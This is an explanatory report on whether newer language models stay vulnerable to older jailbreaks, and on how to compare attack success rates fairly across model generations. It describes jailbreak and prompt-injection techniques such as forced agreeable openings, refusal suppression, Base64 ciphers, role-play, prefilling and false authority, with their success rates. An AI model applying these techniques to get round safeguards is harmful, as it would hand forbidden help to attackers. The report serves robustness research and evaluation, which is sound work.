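Old attacks are still quite good evidence that a model isn't robust, though they are poor evidence that it is. A new model may withstand an old attack simply because its developer trained against it, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". But when a new model fails against a published attack that its predecessor resisted, the developer had the opportunity to prevent that failure.

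The point about complete systems is much stronger, and Anthropic's tests of prompt injection illustrate it. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking, but the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. In tests of agents using a web browser, with the models reasoning before they acted, the attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's additional safeguards on, all four rates were below 1.2%, so the large differences between the models themselves had very little effect on users.

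If safeguards against jailbreaks work similarly, a weaker release may do little damage on the subjects that companies guard most closely. But companies guard only a few subjects that way. On most others, including the disinformation and petty crime that make up much of the older test sets, protection still depends largely on the model's own training, which the next update can weaken.

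## The view that newer models fail in the same ways

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and people who hold this view conclude that the underlying problem hasn't changed. They often confuse two claims that need different evidence. One is that old attacks still work, so anyone can paste a prompt written for last year's model into this year's and get the same forbidden help. The other is that new attacks exploit an old weakness, so a developer can block every known prompt and the model will still be vulnerable to a new one built on the same principle.

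### Two flaws in refusal training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of what that weakness might be. It traces jailbreaks to two flaws in how developers teach models to refuse.

The researchers call one flaw "competing objectives". A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, one attack tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. After that opening, a refusal would be very unlike the text the model learned from, so the model tends to continue. This attack worked on 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers changed the required opening to a plain greeting. Another attack forbids the usual wording of a refusal. It worked 25% of the time, and never when the researchers reversed its rules. So the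 specific instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text around the request.

The other flaw is "mismatched generalisation". A model's refusal training covers a far narrower range of text than the rest of its training, so the model acquires abilities that the refusal training doesn't cover. A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak because it understands more. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Requests in Base64 got harmful answers 34% of the time from GPT-4 and 38% from Claude v1.3, but only 3% from the less capable GPT-3.5, mostly because it couldn't read them.

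The researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which the companies had used to guide their safety training, and labelled the replies by hand. On each of the three models, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for every request. The strongest attacks combined several simple techniques, and the best worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. The researchers also tested 317 requests they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

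Fixing one family of attacks at a time can leave a model open to others, as already happened with Claude v1.3. The model resisted every role-play attack, including a popular one that worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. Anthropic had apparently trained it against role-play in particular, since it refused even a harmless request inside those prompts. But other attacks still got through on all 32 requests.

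Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that larger models wouldn't fix either flaw. The conflict between aims comes from the training objective, which rewards good replies but also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original text prediction. A larger model still has that conflict, and it has more abilities for refusal training to cover. They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read a cipher, for instance, can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

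The paper's argument is about scaling alone, so it doesn't rule out progress by other means. Developers have since worked on both flaws. OpenAI's deliberative alignment should help with ciphers. Classifiers that read the main model's internal activity come close to the parity the paper called for, because they draw on the model's own understanding of the text. A separate classifier also doesn't have to be helpful, so attackers can't exploit a conflict between helpfulness and safety in it.

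### Whether the account fits newer models

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tests the second flaw on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. A single well-known technique had a success rate of 14.3%, and a combination of techniques reached 71.4%. The researchers, who work at a security company, conclude that the model had learned to resist familiar techniques separately but not together.

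This fits the 2023 account, but the evidence is limited. The test used only 70 requests in seven categories, and every rate it reports is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the team counted categories in which the attack worked rather than individual requests. It also gives a result for only one of the three techniques on its own, so the other two might have done well alone.

A more general difficulty is that the account is very flexible. After the fact, almost any successful jailbreak looks like either a conflict of aims or a gap in coverage, so a jailbreak of another new model is weak evidence for the account. Stronger evidence would be a finding that attacks that look different share the same parts or have the same effect inside the model.

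*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) suggests that new attacks reuse parts of old ones, which gives developers something to train against. Dabas and colleagues broke earlier attacks down into basic skills and found that they could describe unseen attacks as combinations of a few of these skills. The more skills they included, the better the descriptions became. Training models on varied combinations of the skills substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including many-turn ones, with little over-refusal.

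Studies of models' internal activity give mixed evidence on whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a pattern of internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found evidence against this. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which jailbreak prompts would succeed, then tested them on a kind of attack left out of their training. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Both results could hold if jailbreaks share one effect and each kind also has effects of its own, but then a defence built on the shared effect would give only limited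 protection.

### Why attacks carry over from one model to another

If attacks exploit something that models have in common, an attack that works on one model should also work on others that process text in a similar way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's "strength" on a model was the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

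To measure how alike two models are, the researchers used only harmless prompts, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. They gave each model the same 10,000 prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, the list of numbers into which the model turns the text. For every prompt, they then noted which 100 other prompts had the closest representations in that model. The similarity of two models is:

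similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one)

Each model has a million such pairs. If two models have half a million in common, their similarity is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other reasonably well. For dissimilar models, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor. The link was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

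Similar models might also have similar safety training, which could explain the result equally well. The researchers therefore made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the imitator on examples of its own refusals so that it would still refuse. When a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The similarity of two other pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three cases, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had not been trained on that model's responses to harmful requests.

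This is the best evidence that different models share a weakness, although imitation changes more about a model than this one measure. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that role-play personas transfer far more often than ciphers. The researchers think attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. They partly disagree with the 2023 account, because they think the flaw lies in the representations themselves as well as in the limited reach of safety training. They recommend external classifiers because training on harmless answers was enough to expose the flaw. None of their 20 models had such protection, and none is more recent than 2024.

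One might expect a model's successor to inherit its weaknesses, since the same company builds both with similar data and methods. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that even repeating the same training changes which prompts work. They started with 75 small base models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three differed only in the random choices made at the start of training and in the order of the text. The team gave every base model the same refusal training twice, with the examples in a different order, and then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models agreed perfectly on which prompts worked more often and which less:

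| Two models with... | Correlation | Prompts that nearly always worked on one and also did on the other |
|---|---|---|
| the same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| the same text, but separate base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| different text and separate base models | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" here means at least nine times in ten. The team also compared 91 attack templates. The best template on one model was still the best in 67% of model pairs after the team repeated the refusal training, but in only 27% after they repeated the whole training.

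If this applies to commercial models, a point release that keeps its base model could keep most of the old vulnerabilities, while a generation trained from scratch would have a somewhat different set even if the company didn't try to fix any. The failure of an old jailbreak prompt would then be weak evidence that the new model is safer. Chang and colleagues deliberately held refusal training constant, but companies also change it between releases.

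The prompts that work on a newer model still overlap heavily with those that worked on the older one. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on another model trained on the same text in a separate run. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the automated judge missed many refusals. By its count, the prompts' average success rate was 53%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 28%.

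### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The strongest case of an old attack still working involves DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, examined the model in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that it refused every harmful request the researchers made directly, on topics covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

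The team then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request, took about 15 minutes of effort and needed only the user prompt. Two other attacks, one based on a false claim of authority and one on prefilling the model's reply, took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

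DeepSeek had received a similar warning more than a year earlier, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025).

FAR.AI's test of V4-Pro clearly shows that old attacks still work on the newer model. It doesn't show whether V4-Pro is more or less robust than V3.2, because FAR.AI didn't run the same requests on both. As with the Qwen models, refusals of direct requests were a poor guide to how well the model resisted attacks. DeepSeek's own service still allowed prefilling, which Anthropic has withdrawn for its newer models.

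Other researchers have tried larger collections of published attacks on several models, with less uniform results. *JailMeter* (2026) tests 11 attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and counts a success only when the reply gives concrete, complete help with the original request. Success rates were lower overall for newer models, most clearly within a family, although larger models were sometimes more vulnerable because they could follow complicated attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), the strongest attacks rebuilt from published papers succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of ten models.

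These studies test old methods, which isn't quite the same as testing old prompts. An automated method such as PAIR writes new prompts for each target, so it can succeed on a new model even if no old prompt still works. Testing whether old prompts still work requires saving those that worked on one generation of models and replaying them on the next.

### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers four of Google's open-weight Gemma models, one from each generation, released between 2024 and 2026: Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion).

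Mitra evolved a separate collection of attacks for each model. The program started with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and combined them with six strategies, such as role-play and false authority, and six encoding options, including no encoding. It then altered and recombined the attacks over 200 rounds of 50 attacks each. To keep one effective trick from dominating the collection, it kept only the attack that a judge model scored highest for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra repeated the process three times per model from different random starting points (seeds), then replayed each finished collection on the other three generations.

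An attack counted as successful if the judge found that the model hadn't refused and that its reply was harmful. These are the average rates, in per cent:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks bred for that model | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Plain requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Bred attacks: cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Bred attacks: misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
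| Bred attacks: chemical and biological | 13.0 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 0.0 |

The top row is further evidence that robustness rises and falls across generations, since Gemma 3 was easier to break than the generation before or after it. The replays matter more for the claim that old attacks still work, and they succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Attack collections developed for other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4.

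Both ranges are lower than the rates for plain requests on the same models, which were 11.3% and 4.6%. On Gemma 1, the replayed attacks succeeded 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, against 5.2% for plain requests. An attacker using another generation's jailbreaks would apparently have done about as well, or better, by making the request plainly. The comparison is rough because the mix of requests differs. The plain test used each of the 400 HarmBench requests once, while the breeding program filled its collections by type of harm and kept the requests that scored best.

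The transfer rates also somewhat understate how well old attacks carried over, because they are calculated over the whole collection, including attacks that never worked on the model they were developed for. Gemma 3's collection succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. By the same calculation, at most about 35% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 2 also worked on Gemma 3.

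The choice of attacks also matters. Five of the six encoding options disguise the text, and Angell and colleagues found that ciphers transfer poorly, so role-play prompts in plain English might have transferred better. Each attack had also evolved to suit one model, unlike a prompt that has become popular online because it works for many people.

The types of harm changed a great deal from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Gemma 4 gave almost no harmful help with cybercrime, narrowly Gemma 3's weakest subject, and none with chemical and biological weapons. Misinformation remained a problem, at 52.8%. The changes are consistent with Google concentrating on the most dangerous subjects, but Mitra had no access to its training methods and can't say what caused them.

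Each new Gemma in the study is also larger than the last, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of generation. Results for some subjects varied widely across the three seeds. Gemma 2's cybercrime rate, for example, was 11.1%, 80.6% or 50.0%, depending on the seed. Gemma 3 ranked above Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 with every seed, but there are only three results per model. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups perfectly, so the smallest possible p-value for a comparison between two models is 2/20, or 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

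The judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, is another source of doubt. Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter model check 52 of the replies, and it agreed with the judge on 34 of the 46 (74%) that the judge had called harmful. Across all 52, the two models' agreement on harmfulness was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The second version of the paper, from November 2026, shows that old disguises often still kept Gemma from refusing but seldom got the forbidden help. The first version had counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so it reported that replayed attacks succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Those rates would be good evidence that old attacks still work, but most of the replies counted as successes were harmless. Mitra also withdrew the first version's claims of statistical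 significance, which came from a programming error.

### Old techniques on current systems

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Gemma models depend on their own refusal training, at least after people download them. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading systems in July 2026 to see how far the results extend to closed systems with more protection. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because companies patch widely shared prompts, and they say that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism". Their results therefore mainly show whether new prompts can exploit old weaknesses.

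The team combined the techniques into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 with expert guidance. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks it found:

| System | Random attacks | Expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
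| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The view that newer models fail in the same ways holds up very well for Grok and Gemini. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. A new release can also fix one subject and leave the rest. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

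The same techniques failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a similar result from another team, using attacks it had tested on other leading models in May 2026. Most of them either failed on GPT-5.6 Sol or were blocked by OpenAI's filters before they reached the model. The team's own attack did much worse than before but still sometimes worked. The researchers had told developers about their findings between the two tests, so the drop could reflect fixes for specific vulnerabilities as well as a generally stronger system.

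The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, so neither result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is secure. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks that don't adapt to the target, while the Institute's specialists develop new attacks against current defences. Their success supports the claim that every system can still be broken, but it doesn't show that the best-defended systems fail for the same reasons as older ones. An attack on GPT-5.6 Sol has to get past separately trained classifiers as well as the model's own refusals, and the 2023 account was mainly about refusals. That account is a much better fit for models that rely on refusal training. One of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed even against an old prompt that anyone could copy.

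## How to compare generations fairly

FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at least 98% of the time. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model gave harmful replies less often to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. Both results can be right, because the two teams used different requests, attacks and judges. If the first result had been for an older model and the second for its successor, the successor would have looked much safer.

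In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that some well-cited jailbreak papers compare results that were measured differently. They liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. A fair comparison of two generations holds everything fixed except the model, or at least reports what else changed.

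### What a success rate combines

For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to answer and the answer has to be harmful. So:

ASR = P(answer) × P(harmful given an answer)

Suppose a model answers 60% of the disguised requests in a test, and half of its answers give harmful help. Its ASR is 30%. Its successor answers only 30% of the requests, and half of those answers are harmful too, so its ASR is 15%. The successor halved the ASR only by answering fewer requests. That is a real improvement if it still answers harmless requests as often as before. If it refuses more of everything, it has only become more cautious. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Testers therefore need to also try harmless requests, ideally including some that look like jailbreaks.

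The second factor can make progress look like decline. *JailMeter*'s tests showed that small models can have a low ASR simply because they can't follow complicated attacks. A more capable successor that refused just as often would therefore have a higher ASR.

Some judges give a graded score that combines both factors. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the formula for a popular one, StrongREJECT:

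score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal always scores 0. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625, which counts as a successful jailbreak if the threshold is 0.5.

### The same requests and the same attacks

Many test sets contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that a large earlier study had treated as harmful and found, for example, one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the set without any jailbreak, and up to 94% in some categories. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were fine. A developer that taught its next model to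 stop refusing harmless questions would get a worse safety score on this set.

The choice of attacks matters as much, because a model's resistance can vary widely between them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s tests of 30 attacks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average ASR of 9%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one worked 82% of the time. Adding a few more attacks like that one would have raised the average a lot without any change to the model, so a comparison of two generations should give the result for each attack.

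If a second language model writes the attacks, testers should use the same one for both generations, since a better attacker will break more models. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the same small Qwen model as the attacker in all their automated attacks, then repeated the tests with a Mistral model to check that the results didn't depend on that choice.

### How many tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work the next time. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

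1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 25 times has about a 53% chance (1 − 0.97^25) of succeeding at least once. A newer model with a 3% attack success rate at one try per request may therefore be no more robust than an older one with a 53% rate at 25 tries.

Some published comparisons give attacks unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which one attack on a Llama 2 model scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. The first attack sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG sampled only one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392).

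He et al. suggest giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model and reporting the success rate at each number. Calls are easy to count, every attack needs them, and real attackers can't make unlimited calls because companies limit usage and suspend suspicious accounts. On a small Llama 3.1 model, with five calls per request, the automated search TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to the prompt's text. With 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The ranking of two model generations could also change with the number of calls, so testing them at a single number isn't enough.

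The formula is only a rough guide because real tries aren't independent. An average success rate of 3% per try could mean that every request has a 3% chance of working, in which case 25 tries would unlock about half of them. It could also mean that three requests in 100 always work and the rest never do, in which case 25 tries would unlock the same three requests as a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the way chances are spread across requests varies in practice. As they made a model's wording more random, the attack's success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but its success rate over 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of working. Adaptive attackers also learn from each failure, which raises their chance on the next try, while a suspended account reduces it to zero.

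Testers also differ in whether they count successful attempts or requests that worked at least once. In the earlier example of 40 requests tried five times each, 30 successes gave an ASR of 15% per attempt, but the share of requests that worked at least once could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Many papers report the share of requests. Others, for example *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), count attempts, and that paper counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges call it harmful.

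Repeating a plain request can work surprisingly well. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the model set to choose its words very randomly, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for one plain try on that model and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. To show that an attack adds something, or that a new model resists it, testers should give plain requests as many tries as disguised ones.

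### What the judge counts

Nguyen and colleagues show how much depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second judge is a classifier that other researchers trained on human preferences, and the third is a Qwen model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

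| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (automated search) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker either. In general, though, disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, and the researchers had no independent labels to check them against. They also asked a Llama 2 model each plain request 100 times. The share of requests with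 at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen judge, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

Studies disagree partly because they define jailbreaks differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges use different definitions of success, so apparent progress from one study to the next can come from a change of judge. In Mitra's replay tests on Gemma, the success rate fell sharply once only harmful responses counted as successes.

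*JailMeter* counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply completely answers the original request. To check this, one language model splits the reply into pieces and another selects those that bear on the request. Two more check whether the selection is relevant and concise, and send it back for revision if it isn't. The final judge receives only the selected pieces, without the story or code that the jailbreak wrapped around them. On 330 human-labelled replies with no obvious refusals, this method was right 97% of the time, compared with 29% to 81% for eight existing judges.

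The judge scored 97% partly because the team labelled the replies by the same definition it built the judge around, and all the replies came from one model. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. Another judge scored 78% without finding a single successful jailbreak, because only about 22% of the replies were successful jailbreaks. The judge with 29% accuracy found nearly all the successful ones, but more than three-quarters of the replies it flagged were failed jailbreaks.

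### How judge errors distort a comparison

Using the same judge for both generations doesn't remove the problem, because it may misread one model's replies more often than the other's. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly calls successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, the measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08, or 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the two systems are equally safe.

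Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harmful help, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges could make similar mistakes with a newer generation that tends to give partial answers where the old one refused outright.

False positives also understate progress when successful jailbreaks become rare. Suppose a new model cuts the true success rate from 20% to 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate falls from 22% to 6.7%, so a tenfold improvement looks like a threefold one. Testers can correct for this if they check samples of each model's replies by hand and report the judge's error rates separately for each model.

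### The settings around the model

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, should be the same for both generations. It should also be realistic, because a test that allows only the most likely reply misses what an ordinary user might get by asking again. Similarly, Zhou and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* that a model that gives one safe reply may still give harmful ones, because a sampled reply is only one of many the model could produce.

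System prompts can matter even more. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three kinds of attack on seven open-weight models with their default settings, then ran the same attacks with five other system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and none mentioned safety. In one case the attack success rate on a Llama 2 model rose from 2% to 58%, and in another the rate on a Llama 3.1 model fell from 54% to 2%. With 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared, a default rate of 14% shifted to between 4% and 64%, depending on the prompt. Plain harmful requests never worked under any of the personalities.

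In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. With five personalities tested, chance could explain some of the small increases, but hardly a rise of 56 points. No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The one that produced the 56-point rise added only four points under another attack on the same model and none under the third. These models are old, but system prompts can still affect which generation resists attacks better, as they did with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Testers should therefore try both generations with several ordinary prompts and report the range.

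Researchers also need to say which safeguards were on. A new model with its classifiers on will usually resist more jailbreaks than an old one without them, even if the models themselves are equally easy to break.

### Why old attacks flatter new models

Developers can train on published test requests as well as published attacks, and either can make a new model look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much training on test requests affects results on HarmBench, which dates from early 2024. Across 13 attacks, the average success rate was 60.0% on two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 19.8% on two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap of 40.2 points. With new requests that had little in common with HarmBench, the gap was still 36.0 points. When the team trained the two older models on HarmBench, the average success rate on them fell to 32.1%, still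 well above the rate on the newer pair. The researchers conclude that most of the newer models' gains come from better safety work.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, though the conclusion may be right. Training on HarmBench closed more than two-thirds of the gap, and it helped almost as much on the fresh requests, where the older models improved by 26.1 points. So the newer models' good results on fresh requests don't rule out that they had trained on HarmBench. The fresh requests also used the same published attacks, which developers could have trained against. All 13 success rates for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are repeated, in the same order, for the retrained Qwen on the fresh requests, which looks like a copying error.

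The choice of newer models matters too. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, two other newer models in the study, both averaged about 62% on HarmBench, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 59%.

A fixed set of attacks can favour the new model even if no developer has seen the attacks. Chang and colleagues found that retraining changes which prompts work. If testers keep the prompts that broke the old model, as OpenAI did for part of its Astra evaluation, some will fail on the successor for that reason alone.

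### Old prompts, new searches and expert time

Testers have three main ways to attack two generations. The easiest is to replay a saved set of prompts on both. This shows how much someone can achieve by copying old jailbreaks from the internet, as many attackers do. A prompt that works is good evidence that the model has a weakness, but failed prompts are only weak evidence that it is robust.

Testers can instead run the same search afresh on each model, with the same attacker, number of calls and judge, so that each model faces prompts made for it. This is the best way to compare large numbers of models, but the result only covers attacks that the search can find. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations of techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so one can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would be. But a skilled attacker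 doesn't combine techniques at random. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks 12 times as often per attack on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two systems that did break. Those jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several subjects.

The third way is to have specialists attack each system and record how long they take to break it, as the AI Security Institute did. This comes closest to testing against a determined attacker, because experts can invent attacks for each system's defences. But expert time is expensive, so there are usually only a few results. These results, including the Institute's 40-fold figure, also depend on the testers' experience and on which attacks are already public. If nobody breaks a system in 40 hours, the test shows only that these testers would need more than 40 hours.

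It helps to both replay old jailbreak prompts on the new model and search for new ones, because the two tests measure different things. If the old prompts fail but a new search succeeds as often as before, the developer has blocked known attacks without making the model harder to break. If the new search also needs many more calls to the model, the evidence of real progress is much stronger, and the next test would be a longer attack by experts.

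### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, published its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sent each one to eight open-weight models in plain form and then disguised by jailbreak techniques. This paired design separates what the disguise adds from what the model would have answered anyway. The main measure is the "Resilience Gap":

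Resilience Gap = safe replies to plain requests (%) − safe replies under attack (%)

Across all models, 88.92% of replies to plain requests were safe, compared with 81.35% of replies to the same requests under 11 attacks. The difference was largest for violent crimes, where unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons, where they rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Models refused plain requests on these subjects most reliably, so the attacks had the most refusals to overcome. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encodings and small changes to the text got them 12% to 15% of the time.

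An earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5, found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop from 19.8 to 7.57 in v1.0 as great progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 figure. The overall gap is low partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and the largest Gemma 4 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without an attack.

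A negative gap may mean that a model detected the jailbreak and refused, that it couldn't interpret the disguised request, or that the judge couldn't interpret the reply. The researchers can't tell which. FAR.AI's results suggest that a negative gap isn't a sign of general robustness, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The MLCommons attacks each consist of a single prompt, and the team chose the attacks' settings by testing them on other models.

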